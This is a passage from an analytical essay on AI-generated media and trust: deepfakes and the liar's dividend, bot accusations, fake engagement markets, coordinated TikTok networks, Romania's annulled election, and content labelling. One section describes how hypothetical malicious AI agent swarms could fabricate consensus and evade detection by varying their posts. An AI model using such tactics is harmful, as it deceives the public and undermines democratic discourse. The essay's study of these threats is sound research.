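| Discernment | 24 points | 24 points |
| True items believed (of 950) | 570 | 475 |
| False items believed (of 50) | 18 | 13 |

The reader avoids five false beliefs and gives up 95 true ones. In signal detection theory, *d′* measures the ability to tell true items from fake ones, and it hardly changes (0.61 before, 0.64 after). The response bias, *c*, falls from −0.05 to −0.32, a clear lean towards "fake". If half of the items were false, the same shift would remove 50 true beliefs and 50 false ones, so general suspicion loses the most true beliefs for each false one avoided where fakes are rare.

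In the real ratings that Pfänder and Altay pooled, people were good at telling true news from false. They already erred towards doubt, though, because they were better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. They showed a marked bias towards disbelief when a story did not suit their political side, but no clear bias when it did. Viewers in the deepfake tests leaned towards "real" instead, but they were judging whether a clip was synthetic, not whether a news story was true.

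### Warnings about AI

Warnings about AI can produce blanket doubt, though the measured effect is small. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 897 Canadian adults in *Echoes of Doubt*. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, another watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items had really happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

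The odds of answering "fake" were 16% higher in the disinformation group than in the control group, a difference of roughly four percentage points. Belief in genuine items fell about as much as belief in false ones. Participants could barely tell the two apart with or without the warning (*d′* of 0.14 and 0.12). Response bias (*c*) moved from −0.07 to −0.22, a change that could be due to chance. Most people who saw the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

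The video explained that fakes exist but not how to spot them. Specific advice seems to work better. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short tips about particular visual flaws helped people detect fake images without making them doubt real ones. Participants judged images alone, where such tips are easier to apply than in a news story. The tips also go out of date when new generators stop producing those flaws.

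### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for what a guilty person gains when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. Suppose a genuine recording of a politician saying something offensive comes out, and the politician calls it a fake. Viewers know that software could have made it and that they might not notice, so some believe the recording less, and loyal supporters have a reason to ignore it. The politician keeps support they would otherwise have lost, even though nobody fabricated anything.

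The spread of AI content can help a lying politician by making viewers more likely to assume that a recording is fake. Suppose that innocent politicians always call a fake recording fake, and that guilty ones call a genuine recording fake half of the time. By Bayes' rule, a viewer who starts out thinking that 5% of such recordings are fake would raise that estimate to about 10% after a denial, while a viewer who starts at 30% would raise it to 46%. If every guilty politician called genuine recordings fake, a denial would carry no information and the estimates would stay at 5% and 30%, but the liar would still benefit from the higher starting point.

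*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the main experiments, five surveys of more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which politicians who had since left office made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some then saw an invented reply that called the story misinformation. The reply either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more (informational uncertainty) or blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters (oppositional rallying).

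When participants had read about the scandal, both replies raised support for the politician compared with silence, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first survey, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

The replies did much less against video, which matters more for TikTok. Three of four tests showed no clear gain in support. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That survey took place just after the American midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger, and more participants had heard of deepfakes than in 2021. The wording also differed, as the politician only had to deny a story in the text version but had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake in the video version.

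Whether the gain depends on the public's fear of fakes is less clear. In one survey, Schiff and colleagues compared the uncertainty reply, which calls the story misinformation, with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The uncertainty reply beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the plain denial (0.06) could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, and this comparison does not show that they gain more from doing so now.

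The replies did not always work by changing what people believed. In the last survey, the only one with a direct question about whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier surveys used a vaguer question and showed no consistent change, so some people may reward a politician for fighting back while still thinking the story is true.

A later experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. The participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Most were students and were recruited through German-language channels in early 2024. They rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake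 claim and 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the claim also rated the footage as more likely to have been manipulated.

Grohmann and colleagues argue that earlier results understated the tactic's effect because half of the videos were somewhat familiar to participants. The choice of an apology as the comparison matters at least as much. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the charge, so the gap includes the damage done by confessing, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap. Doubt about video seems to have been high already, since participants who had just read one politician's apology still rated his genuine footage 4.1 on the manipulation scale, where 4 means undecided.

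Both experiments used politicians whom participants had little reason to care about. In Sudan, the tactic failed with people who did care. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two others, but later investigation showed it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his post and found that 91.4% distrusted the claim and 1.9% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, local jargon and private jokes. Others said they had known his character for years, an argument that does not depend on technology. The argument about AI's limits was reasonable in 2023 but weakens as voice models improve.

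Mohamed also looked at replies to a real deepfake from March 2024, in which the head of Sudan's army appeared to plan an attack on civilians. About 82% of the most-liked comments expressed distrust of the post, but only a tenth of the reasons given involved AI. People more often objected to the person who had posted it, and some accepted the recording as real and defended the general. These comments are a poor sample of the public, but in both cases people seem to have relied more on their opinion of those involved than on how the recording sounded.

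People can also disbelieve genuine footage even when the person in it insists it is real. During the 2026 Iran war, AI-generated videos were so common that people wrongly identified a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI, according to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*. The article cites a New York Times report of 17 March about a "proof of life" video that Netanyahu had posted. Another video is weak evidence for people who already doubt video. Schiff and colleagues had anticipated the problem, suggesting that public figures who tell the truth about a fake may get no dividend either.

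### People taken for machines

Unlike a prime minister, an ordinary user who gets the reply "you're a bot" has few ways to show that they are real. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected 22 million English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot", and used a language model to identify more than 9 million in which one user accused another of being a bot. Such accusations became much more common around 2017.

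Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that people had come to use "bot" mostly to dehumanise the person they were talking to. Calling an opponent a machine is harsher than calling them wrong, because no one is obliged to answer a machine. They discuss an earlier study of 525 comments on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages before the 2019 election, in which commenters used the word to belittle right-wing voters. In an experiment by other researchers, experienced Twitter users were more likely to take accounts with opposing views for bots, but participants in general were not.

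Some of the millions of accused accounts must have been automated, but nobody has a reliable list of them. Assenmacher and colleagues therefore advise against using accusations to train bot detectors. They also call for research on how the accusations affect the people who receive them, because the size of the harm remains unknown. This evidence all comes from platforms built around text. TikTok creators who show their face and use their voice can offer more proof that they are human than Twitter users can, but that proof is weaker now that software can generate both.

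Writers face a related suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found complaints that AI had written the book in 4.4% of them. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but that figure comes from only 13 reviews. Gardening books came second at 5.7%, with reviewers pointing to authors who did not seem to exist and to AI-generated pictures. One book averaged 4.1 stars even though reviewers alleged AI authorship in half of its critical reviews, so a shopper who looked only at the rating would have missed the dispute.

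The study separates two kinds of accusation. In some cases, several reviewers of the same book independently cited concrete evidence, such as passages that looked like pasted chatbot answers. In others, "AI-generated" just meant shallow or formulaic. The second kind threatens human authors, because plenty of people wrote formulaic books before ChatGPT. Complaints about thin content were also far more common in reviews where AI was suspected than in other critical reviews. The study measured what reviewers alleged, not who wrote the books, so it cannot show how often they were right. It cites evidence that people who use language models every day for writing can recognise AI-written non-fiction quite accurately, and such people probably buy many of the books about AI.

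Suspicion can harm people even when no one accuses them publicly. Researchers first described the Replicant Effect, the distrust of suspected AI writing in settings that mix it with human writing, in online profiles. The effect depends on what the reader believes, so a human whose profile reads like a chatbot's should lose trust too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that Amazon is also a mixed setting, because buyers can suspect any title whose origin they cannot check. Where synthetic content is rare and people often misjudge what is synthetic, most of those who lose trust will have been wrongly suspected.

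### Whether AI explains the fall in trust

Trust in news has fallen to its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. In the institute's Digital News Report 2026, a survey of almost 100,000 people, 37% said they trust the news, and trust fell in 29 of 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Several causes other than AI would produce the same decline.

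Average trust in news could fall because people change where they get it, even if nobody thinks worse of any particular source. For the first time, more people worldwide use social media and video platforms for news than use television or news organisations' own sites and apps. Pfänder and Altay note that people trust news less on social media than on news websites.

Politics is another source of distrust. Populist leaders in many countries have spent years attacking journalists and calling accurate reports fake news. Trust in American media was also low before video generators became good. In surveys by Schiff and colleagues, between 23% and 33% of people in the control groups said they trusted the media, and the last survey dates from the month ChatGPT came out.

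Trust has also declined in institutions that have little to do with deepfakes. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about jobs and unemployment fell from 25% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, and from 26% to 16% for information about health care. AI fakes are unlikely to explain the loss of trust in unemployment figures, and a new administration took office between the two polls.

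The Digital News Report's lead author, Jim Egan, mentions another cause, the relentless competition for people's attention, which leads some to disengage and leaves many unsure what to trust. AI slop adds to that competition, so it may contribute to distrust without fooling anyone. But a single annual average cannot separate these causes. Distrust can also be either a cause or a result of suspicion. In the experiment by Grohmann and colleagues, people who trusted the media less were more likely to think the genuine video was manipulated, perhaps because they already expected to be deceived.

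Experiments can isolate the effect of AI, and the best one found that a reminder about fakes lowered trust slightly but brought readers back to a newspaper. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which was run with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large and respected German daily. In February and March 2025, about 17,000 of its readers took one of two quizzes. In one, they saw three pairs of pictures and had to pick the AI-generated picture in each. In the other, they saw real news pictures and had to identify the countries where they were taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right and 88% of the location questions.

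The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including TikTok and the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. (The drop was 0.1 in an earlier version, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025).) Trust in TikTok could not fall much, since readers in the control group rated it 0.26 out of 3, compared with 2.91 for the newspaper.

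Over the next three days, however, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than the others. After five months, their retention rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher, so the newspaper had lost roughly a third fewer subscribers in this group. Campante and colleagues estimate that this retention would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

Their explanation is that readers choose sources by comparing them. Suppose a reader rates a newspaper 9 out of 10 for reliability and a video feed 5. After learning how good fakes have become, the reader lowers these ratings to 8 and 2. Trust in both has fallen, but the newspaper's lead has grown from 4 points to 6, so it has become more useful. The readers' own ratings support this only in part. Trust fell by more points for Instagram and the tabloid Bild than for the Süddeutsche Zeitung, but trust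 in TikTok, already near the bottom of the scale, fell about as much as trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. The amount readers said they would pay for news also did not change.

This result deserves as much weight as the fall in trust because it measures what thousands of people did, not only what they said. But about 94% of the participants already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, with no effect among light ones, so we can infer little about people who have no trusted newspaper to return to. When the researchers repeated the quiz with 1,683 other people in February 2026, it no longer raised concern, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the first. Perhaps people had already learned from a year of AI videos what the quiz was meant to show. If the extra demand depended on surprise, publishers may not be able to create it again.

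The two results are consistent if suspicion moves people's attention from unknown sources to familiar ones. Egan observes that people still largely trust the news providers they know best. That trust gives long-established newspapers an opportunity, but it puts honest people with no followers at a disadvantage, because TikTok shows their videos to viewers who have never heard of them.

### Viewers who do not need a human

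The harms described so far matter only if viewers want a human behind what they watch, and sometimes they do not. For example, viewers have no need to verify an AI-generated video, with 186.5 million views, in which a poor ginger cat saves for an engagement ring but loses his partner to a rich white cat with a luxury car.

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, defend such content on two grounds, the first of which is economic. People want more specialised content than humans can supply, because many audiences are too small to cover the cost of production. Suppose a video earns $5 per 1,000 views. If it costs $1,000 to make, it needs 200,000 views to pay for itself, which is more than a cartoon about an obscure hobby is likely to get. If a generator makes it for $9, it needs only 1,800. AI can also put a viewer's friend or relative into a scene that may interest only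 people who know them.

The second ground is aesthetic. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed popular songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch, mechanical and formulaic. Americans now treat many of those songs as classics, and Rockwell has his own museum. Kommers and colleagues argue that people can likewise use slop to express an identity or share a feeling, even if the material is poor.

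The economic argument explains why slop exists better than it shows that slop does good. By the paper's own account, slop's uses include propaganda for dictators and pointless documents for office workers, so a social function can be harmful. High view counts are also ambiguous evidence of demand when a recommender chooses the videos and bots can inflate the numbers. The comparison with kitsch is incomplete too, because Rockwell's audience knew a person had painted the pictures.

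Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit communities, one of them devoted to TikTok videos. The most common theme, which they recorded 305 times, was that the content was defective, with merged bodies, stories that made no sense, or scenes of cruelty to animals and children. Another 110 instances concerned platforms that kept recommending slop, including to people who said they had repeatedly pressed "not interested".

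Enjoyment appeared 68 times. Some users found the cats cute or said they never skipped such videos, and others called them a guilty pleasure. That is a fair number for a sample that almost guaranteed hostility, since people who simply like a video seldom call it slop. For the same reason, the study cannot show what share of viewers enjoy AI content, but it does confirm that some enjoy it knowing it is AI.

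Objections to the lack of a human maker were less common, at 35 instances, but they are the hardest for defenders of AI images to answer. Better generators can fix visual errors, such as a cat's third leg, but they cannot satisfy someone who wants to know that a person meant what the picture expresses. For example, one user approved of an AI image's supportive message about transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it.

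Li and Banks also describe a user whose parents stopped taking prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements. The parents may not have cared whether a human made the advertisements, but they needed the medical advice to be true. The defence of slop works well for the cat with the ring because viewers don't rely on anything in the video, but it does not cover a synthetic doctor, whose viewers may act on what they hear.

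## Synthetic crowds and false agreement

A viewer who cannot check what a synthetic doctor says can still look at the likes and comments under the video. If dozens of people write that the remedy worked for them, the claim seems safer to believe. Psychologists call this social proof, the use of other people's behaviour as evidence of what is true, useful or normal. Relying on it saves effort and often works, because other people may know something the viewer doesn't. People also want to know which opinions are common around them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that citizens adjust their opinions to their peers' norms more than to evidence.

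Likes also influence TikTok's recommender, so an operator who buys them may gain a larger audience as well as a higher count.

### Fifty people or one operator

Fifty agreeing comments from 50 people look the same as 50 from one operator, but they are very different evidence. Suppose anyone who has tried a supplement has a 60% chance of judging correctly whether it works. A favourable comment is then 1.5 times as likely if the supplement works (60%) as if it doesn't (40%). These ratios multiply when people judge independently, so ten favourable comments from ten people are about 58 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't, and 50 from 50 people are more than 600 million times as likely. If one honest customer writes all 50 from different accounts, the ratio stays at 1.5. If an operator would praise the supplement whether or not it works, the ratio is 1 and the comments are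 no evidence.

Real commenters are never fully independent, because they read one another and often share the same sources. If *n* judgements have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judgements. At a correlation of 0.1, 50 comments are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and 1,000 comments to about ten. Crowds can outperform experts when their members' errors cancel out, but this depends on independence, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, because errors that everyone shares do not cancel.

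Bought agreement also makes genuine agreement weaker evidence. Suppose that, without bought comments, the comments under a supplement video would be overwhelmingly favourable half the time if the supplement works and once in 1,000 times if it doesn't. Such comments are then 500 times as likely if the supplement works. If operators buy favourable comments for 1% of videos, regardless of the product, the ratio falls to about 46. At 10%, it is about 5. A viewer who knows this should give favourable comments much less weight, including those from honest customers.

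### What a false crowd costs

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly tests how easily it can buy such agreement. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team set up 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement from commercial providers. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 17,600 comments, 37,800 likes, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views.

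The exact price of these purchases is unclear. The study gives it as €252, but gives the same figure for a separate advertising test, whose two parts cost €130 and €121. It also lists ten cryptocurrency payments to providers, worth about $230 in total, so the purchases seem to have cost a few hundred euros. At €252, each like, comment, share or view would have cost about a quarter of a cent.

The team checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts behind it after five:

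| Platform | Fake engagement still online | Fake accounts removed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

The study gives two figures for the share of fake engagement that survived on TikTok, 83.13% in its text and 68.13% in its table. The lower figure would rank TikTok third best of the seven platforms, and the higher one fifth. Both are an improvement on 2024, when 99.85% survived. But TikTok was by far the worst at removing fake accounts. It seems to have deleted some fake likes and comments while leaving nearly all the accounts that produced them, and those accounts can fill more orders for fake engagement. VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place, so viewers still saw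 the inflated counts.

In the advertising test, none of the fake comments that the team ordered for its TikTok advertisements appeared, whereas its Instagram advertisements received more than three times the number ordered. TikTok's defences may have blocked the comments, or a provider may have failed to deliver them.

The experiment shows that false agreement is cheap to buy and often lasts for weeks, but it did not test whether real users believed it. Most of the other content these fake accounts promoted was also commercial or otherwise non-political, especially cryptocurrency scams. One provider's wallet received about $265,000 between September 2023 and October 2025. At a quarter of a cent each, that would pay for roughly 100 million likes, comments, shares or views.

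### Coordinated accounts on TikTok

Outsiders can sometimes find a false crowd by looking for similarities that independent people would rarely produce. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on about 793,000 videos on the American presidential election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024. The researchers linked accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, sent viewers to the same website or repeatedly posted within the same five minutes. They gave common hashtags less weight, then kept only the accounts with the strongest links to many others.

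For August, this method found 68 accounts whose names began with the same candidate's name. They posted within minutes of one another, and all their videos carried the same "Team" watermark. The same sequence of five hashtags appeared in 624 video descriptions. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voiceovers, in nine types of voice. A viewer who saw several of these videos could have thought they came from different supporters.

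In September, another group of 68 accounts showed political footage on one side of the screen and unrelated scenes, such as chocolate-making, on the other. This may have helped the copies escape detection. A third group promoted a film about a rival candidate by linking to the same web page, and grew from 16 accounts in August to 33 in September. Other groups had no obvious political aim. One sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and another added election keywords to appeals for donations to families in Gaza.

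Similar opinions alone did not reveal coordination. When Luceri and colleagues compared the wording of comments or the speech in videos, they mostly found committed partisans who made the same points and reused the same clips. Even the stronger signals do not identify who controlled the accounts, since volunteers could also agree on a name, a watermark and a schedule. The 68 accounts in these groups were only about 0.03% of the users in the data. The researchers set strict thresholds to avoid accusing genuine users, so they probably missed other networks. They did not measure whether the videos changed anyone's opinion or vote.

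Fan communities are especially hard to tell from organised campaigns. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, found 45 TikTok accounts that showed signs of a coordinated campaign for Alice Guo, a local politician under investigation over alleged links to illegal gambling operators. From May to December 2024, the accounts posted playful edits of her photographs and videos and reposted one another's content, as K-pop fans do. People who checked Twitter accounts with Botometer seldom suspected fan accounts.

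The AI news presenters aimed at Singapore and Malaysia gave the impression that many unconnected commentators had reached the same conclusion. The network's 30 accounts reused voices and scripts with different faces, according to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). The News International reports that half of the accounts shared audio tracks. The videos repeatedly portrayed Singapore's fortunes as dependent on China. One falsely claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had begged China and Indonesia not to let a new shipping route bypass Singapore's port.

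The original investigation, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026), counted about 500 false or misleading videos with more than 3 million views in total. They averaged about 6,000 views each, roughly twice the average for TikTok posts in Steel and colleagues' data. That is a substantial audience for invented news but not a huge one, and the same people may have watched many of the videos. Repeat viewers would have been the most exposed to the false agreement, because one video cannot give the impression that many people agree.

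Operators can also gain credibility by using an established name. Indicator's *101 tiktok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* documents accounts that posed as real news outlets and had 5.5 million followers between them. Those follower counts made the accounts look even more genuine.

### Romania's annulled election

Suspicion that a candidate's support on TikTok was partly fake helped to overturn a presidential election in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23%. He had campaigned heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It cited undeclared campaign funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI, which it said had distorted the competition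 between candidates.

Those events are undisputed, but many of the authorities' claims about the TikTok campaign were allegations. Intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described payments of $381,000 from one TikTok user to people who promoted Georgescu. The documents suggested that a state was involved and noted similarities with Russian operations elsewhere, but did not publicly prove that Russia controlled the accounts. Russia denied interfering.

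Romanian journalists later reported that the tax authority had found that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival of Georgescu, was behind one influencer campaign that helped him. The party said it had paid for a general campaign about voting and had not meant to promote him. If the report is right, at least part of the apparent foreign operation had a domestic source. The influencers were real people working from a shared brief, so their posts were not independent, but a search for bots would have missed them.

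Nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. About 2.1 million real people voted for Georgescu. Some may have first heard of him through artificially promoted videos, but they may also have liked what he said or wanted to punish the established parties. The court did not need to know how many votes had changed, because it ruled on whether the contest had been fair.

The suspicion had political effects whether or not the accounts had changed the result. Officials barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. Supporters of the annulment saw it as a defence against manipulation, while critics, including the American vice president, JD Vance, thought a court had overruled voters on weak evidence. Neither side could settle the dispute by counting fake accounts, because a count would not show how many voters the accounts had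 persuaded.

### The argument about AI swarms

The networks on TikTok were detectable because they repeated themselves. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI agents could avoid this repetition. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

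Such a swarm could fabricate consensus by joining communities that rarely talk to each other. Each agent would learn a community's slang and concerns and build a history there before raising the operator's idea in its members' own terms. Members would see apparently unrelated people, some from the other political side, come to the same view. Some real members would then repeat it. The usual detection methods would struggle because they look for accounts that behave too much alike.

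One objection to this argument is that a well-known earlier attempt failed. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, and that it depended on human staff, whose cost and speed limited what it could try.

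The 2016 result has more than one possible explanation. If the agency failed because its posts were crude or reached few people, AI agents could do better, especially on TikTok, where an account needs no followers to find an audience. If it failed because political opinions are hard to change, a swarm would produce many more posts to little effect. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, which counts against the second explanation. But those experiments tested persuasion by a model, while the swarm argument depends on the effect of a crowd of accounts that seem to agree.

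Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional, because platforms could stop rewarding coordinated posting and users could move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI provides translation, volume and variety.

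Parts of this already exist. The team at the NATO centre built a system that, once running, wrote posts, made images and videos, and published them on every platform in the test without human help. However, the accounts did not adapt to one another or to an audience. In an analysis for the same study, Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, found that newer fake accounts increasingly comment under popular posts by journalists and influencers, where real people are already talking. In discussions of a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic. It used a proprietary system, so outsiders cannot easily check the error rate.

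### What experiments have found

A field experiment on the discussion site Reddit suggests that simple forms of approval may have little influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards worth one dollar to fairly inexperienced users between April 2025 and January 2026. The awards came from either an account that looked human or one that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

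None of the awards made recipients write more than the control group over the next 12 hours, and people who won a bot's lottery wrote less. Posts by people whom the human-looking account had praised for moral integrity received more votes, but this effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The lottery result also needs caution, because the researchers had planned such a correction but reported uncorrected results. Recipients did notice who had contacted them, and were much more likely to reply privately to the apparent human than to the bot.

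The experiment is only a partial test of the swarm argument. It measured activity, not opinions, and each person received one award from one account, whereas a swarm's influence would come from many accounts that seem to agree. An earlier and larger Reddit experiment found that anonymous awards did increase contributions. Oda and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Reddit changed its award system or because users have become more cynical about easy gestures such as likes. If users have become more cynical, operators have a reason to switch from buying likes to simulating conversation.

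AI can change a conversation even when every participant is human. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 680 Americans, in groups of five, discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help, while others had a chatbot, conversation starters, feedback on drafts or suggested replies. All four tools made comments longer, and the chatbot raised the average from about 19 words to 29. But participants gave more "dislike" reactions in every group with AI, and rated the discussion less informative and lower in quality in the groups with the chatbot or conversation starters.

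The suggested replies are the most relevant to false agreement. The tool offered replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, and participants chose agreement 49% of the time (51% in the political discussion) and disagreement 21%. A reader of such a thread might see more agreement than the participants felt, because agreeing took one click and avoided an argument. But the figures don't show that the tool increased agreement, since people may agree just as often when they write their own replies.

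The tools also increased suspicion. In groups without AI help, participants thought that about 14% of the others were using it, compared with 38% to 44% in groups that had it. This fits the prediction by Schroeder and colleagues that people will trust one another less as they realise how much online speech may be AI-generated.

Neither experiment shows that a false crowd changes what people believe, and the studies of TikTok networks only count accounts, videos and views. A direct test would show people the same video with different numbers of apparently independent supporters, then measure their opinions immediately and again some weeks later. In a second version, researchers could reveal that one operator controlled all the accounts and see whether people return to their original view. Until researchers run such tests on realistic feeds, they will know much more about how cheaply operators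 can fake agreement than about how well it persuades people.

### When everyone else is AI

On Social.AI, an app that resembles a social network, users know from the start that every other account is an AI agent. *When Nobody Around Is Real* describes a study in which 20 people used the app for a week and kept diaries. They were recruited through an American university and by word of mouth, and none had used the app regularly before.

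At first, many people responded to the agents much as they would to a human audience. One wrote that all the replies made them "feel like a celebrity", and another felt less alone. Some got useful advice on exercise or careers. They reacted this way even though they knew the crowd was artificial, so disclosing that an account is automated may not remove all of its social effect.

The feeling did not last. *When Nobody Around Is Real* records 75 positive observations in the diaries and 148 negative ones. The most common complaint, with 80 observations, was that the replies were too similar. One participant chose different types of follower, hoping for more variety, but got much the same responses. Another no longer wanted to communicate because the agents always agreed. Since the agents would have approved of almost any post, users could not judge from their approval whether a particular post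 was good.

Other participants found the attention tiring. Replying to one agent brought more replies, and some agents kept asking for updates on earlier posts. One user felt pressure to think of something worth posting, and another felt guilty that so many replies existed only for his amusement. By the fifth day, one participant felt lonelier than he would have without the app.

The study also analysed 883 public comments about Social.AI. Short reactions were more often positive (96) than negative (67), but in 86 comments people feared that AI would drown out human voices online, and in 72 they dismissed the app's social life as an illusion. The diary writers worried less about such large dangers, perhaps because they could stop using the app whenever they liked.

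The study covered only twenty people for one week, which is too little to show how most users would react, and it had no comparison group on an ordinary social network. Agents that disagreed with one another and replied at different times might have held people's interest for longer. Several participants wanted such agents because they missed reading other people's arguments without joining in. This was impossible on Social.AI, where the agents spoke only to the user.

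## Labels, provenance data and account removal

Users of Social.AI knew that every other account was automated. TikTok users can know that a video is AI-generated only if somebody discloses it, usually with a label. The label may come from the creator, data in the file, a hidden watermark or software that recognises AI content.

### How a video gets its label

TikTok requires creators to label AI-generated or heavily edited content that shows realistic-looking scenes or people. They can switch on the official label or disclose the AI in a clear caption, watermark or sticker. Disclosure works with any tool but depends on creators' honesty, and even those who aren't trying to deceive viewers have reasons not to disclose. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a finance creator who used AI to adapt magazine images to a layout. The creator considered the edits too minor to disclose and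 feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past.

The second source is provenance data, which follows a standard maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A tool that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called Content Credentials, of how it made or edited a file. TikTok can check the signature to see whether anyone has altered the record, then add a label without asking the creator. TikTok was the first social media company to agree to label AI content this way, according to Fortune (2024), and it joined the coalition's steering committee in July 2026.

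A Content Credentials record is attached to the file but is not part of the picture, so it is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and a program that re-encodes a video may not copy it. Some tools never attach one. The record also describes where a file came from, not whether its message is true, so genuine war footage with a false caption could have a valid record.

An invisible watermark is harder to lose than an attached record because it is a pattern in the picture, which software can read but people cannot see. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a watermark that only TikTok can read. TikTok adds it to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads that carry Content Credentials. If someone downloads such a video, edits it and posts it again, the watermark can help TikTok restore the label. But TikTok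 has no reason to add a watermark if someone makes a video elsewhere and strips its Content Credentials before the first upload.

Automatic detection can be used on content that carries no mark. TikTok says it uses its own detection models, but research detectors often fail on new generators. Even a good detector would make many mistakes at TikTok's scale. Users uploaded about 269 million posts a day in 2024, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-made posts would mislabel more than 2.5 million a day. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had falsely flagged their images.

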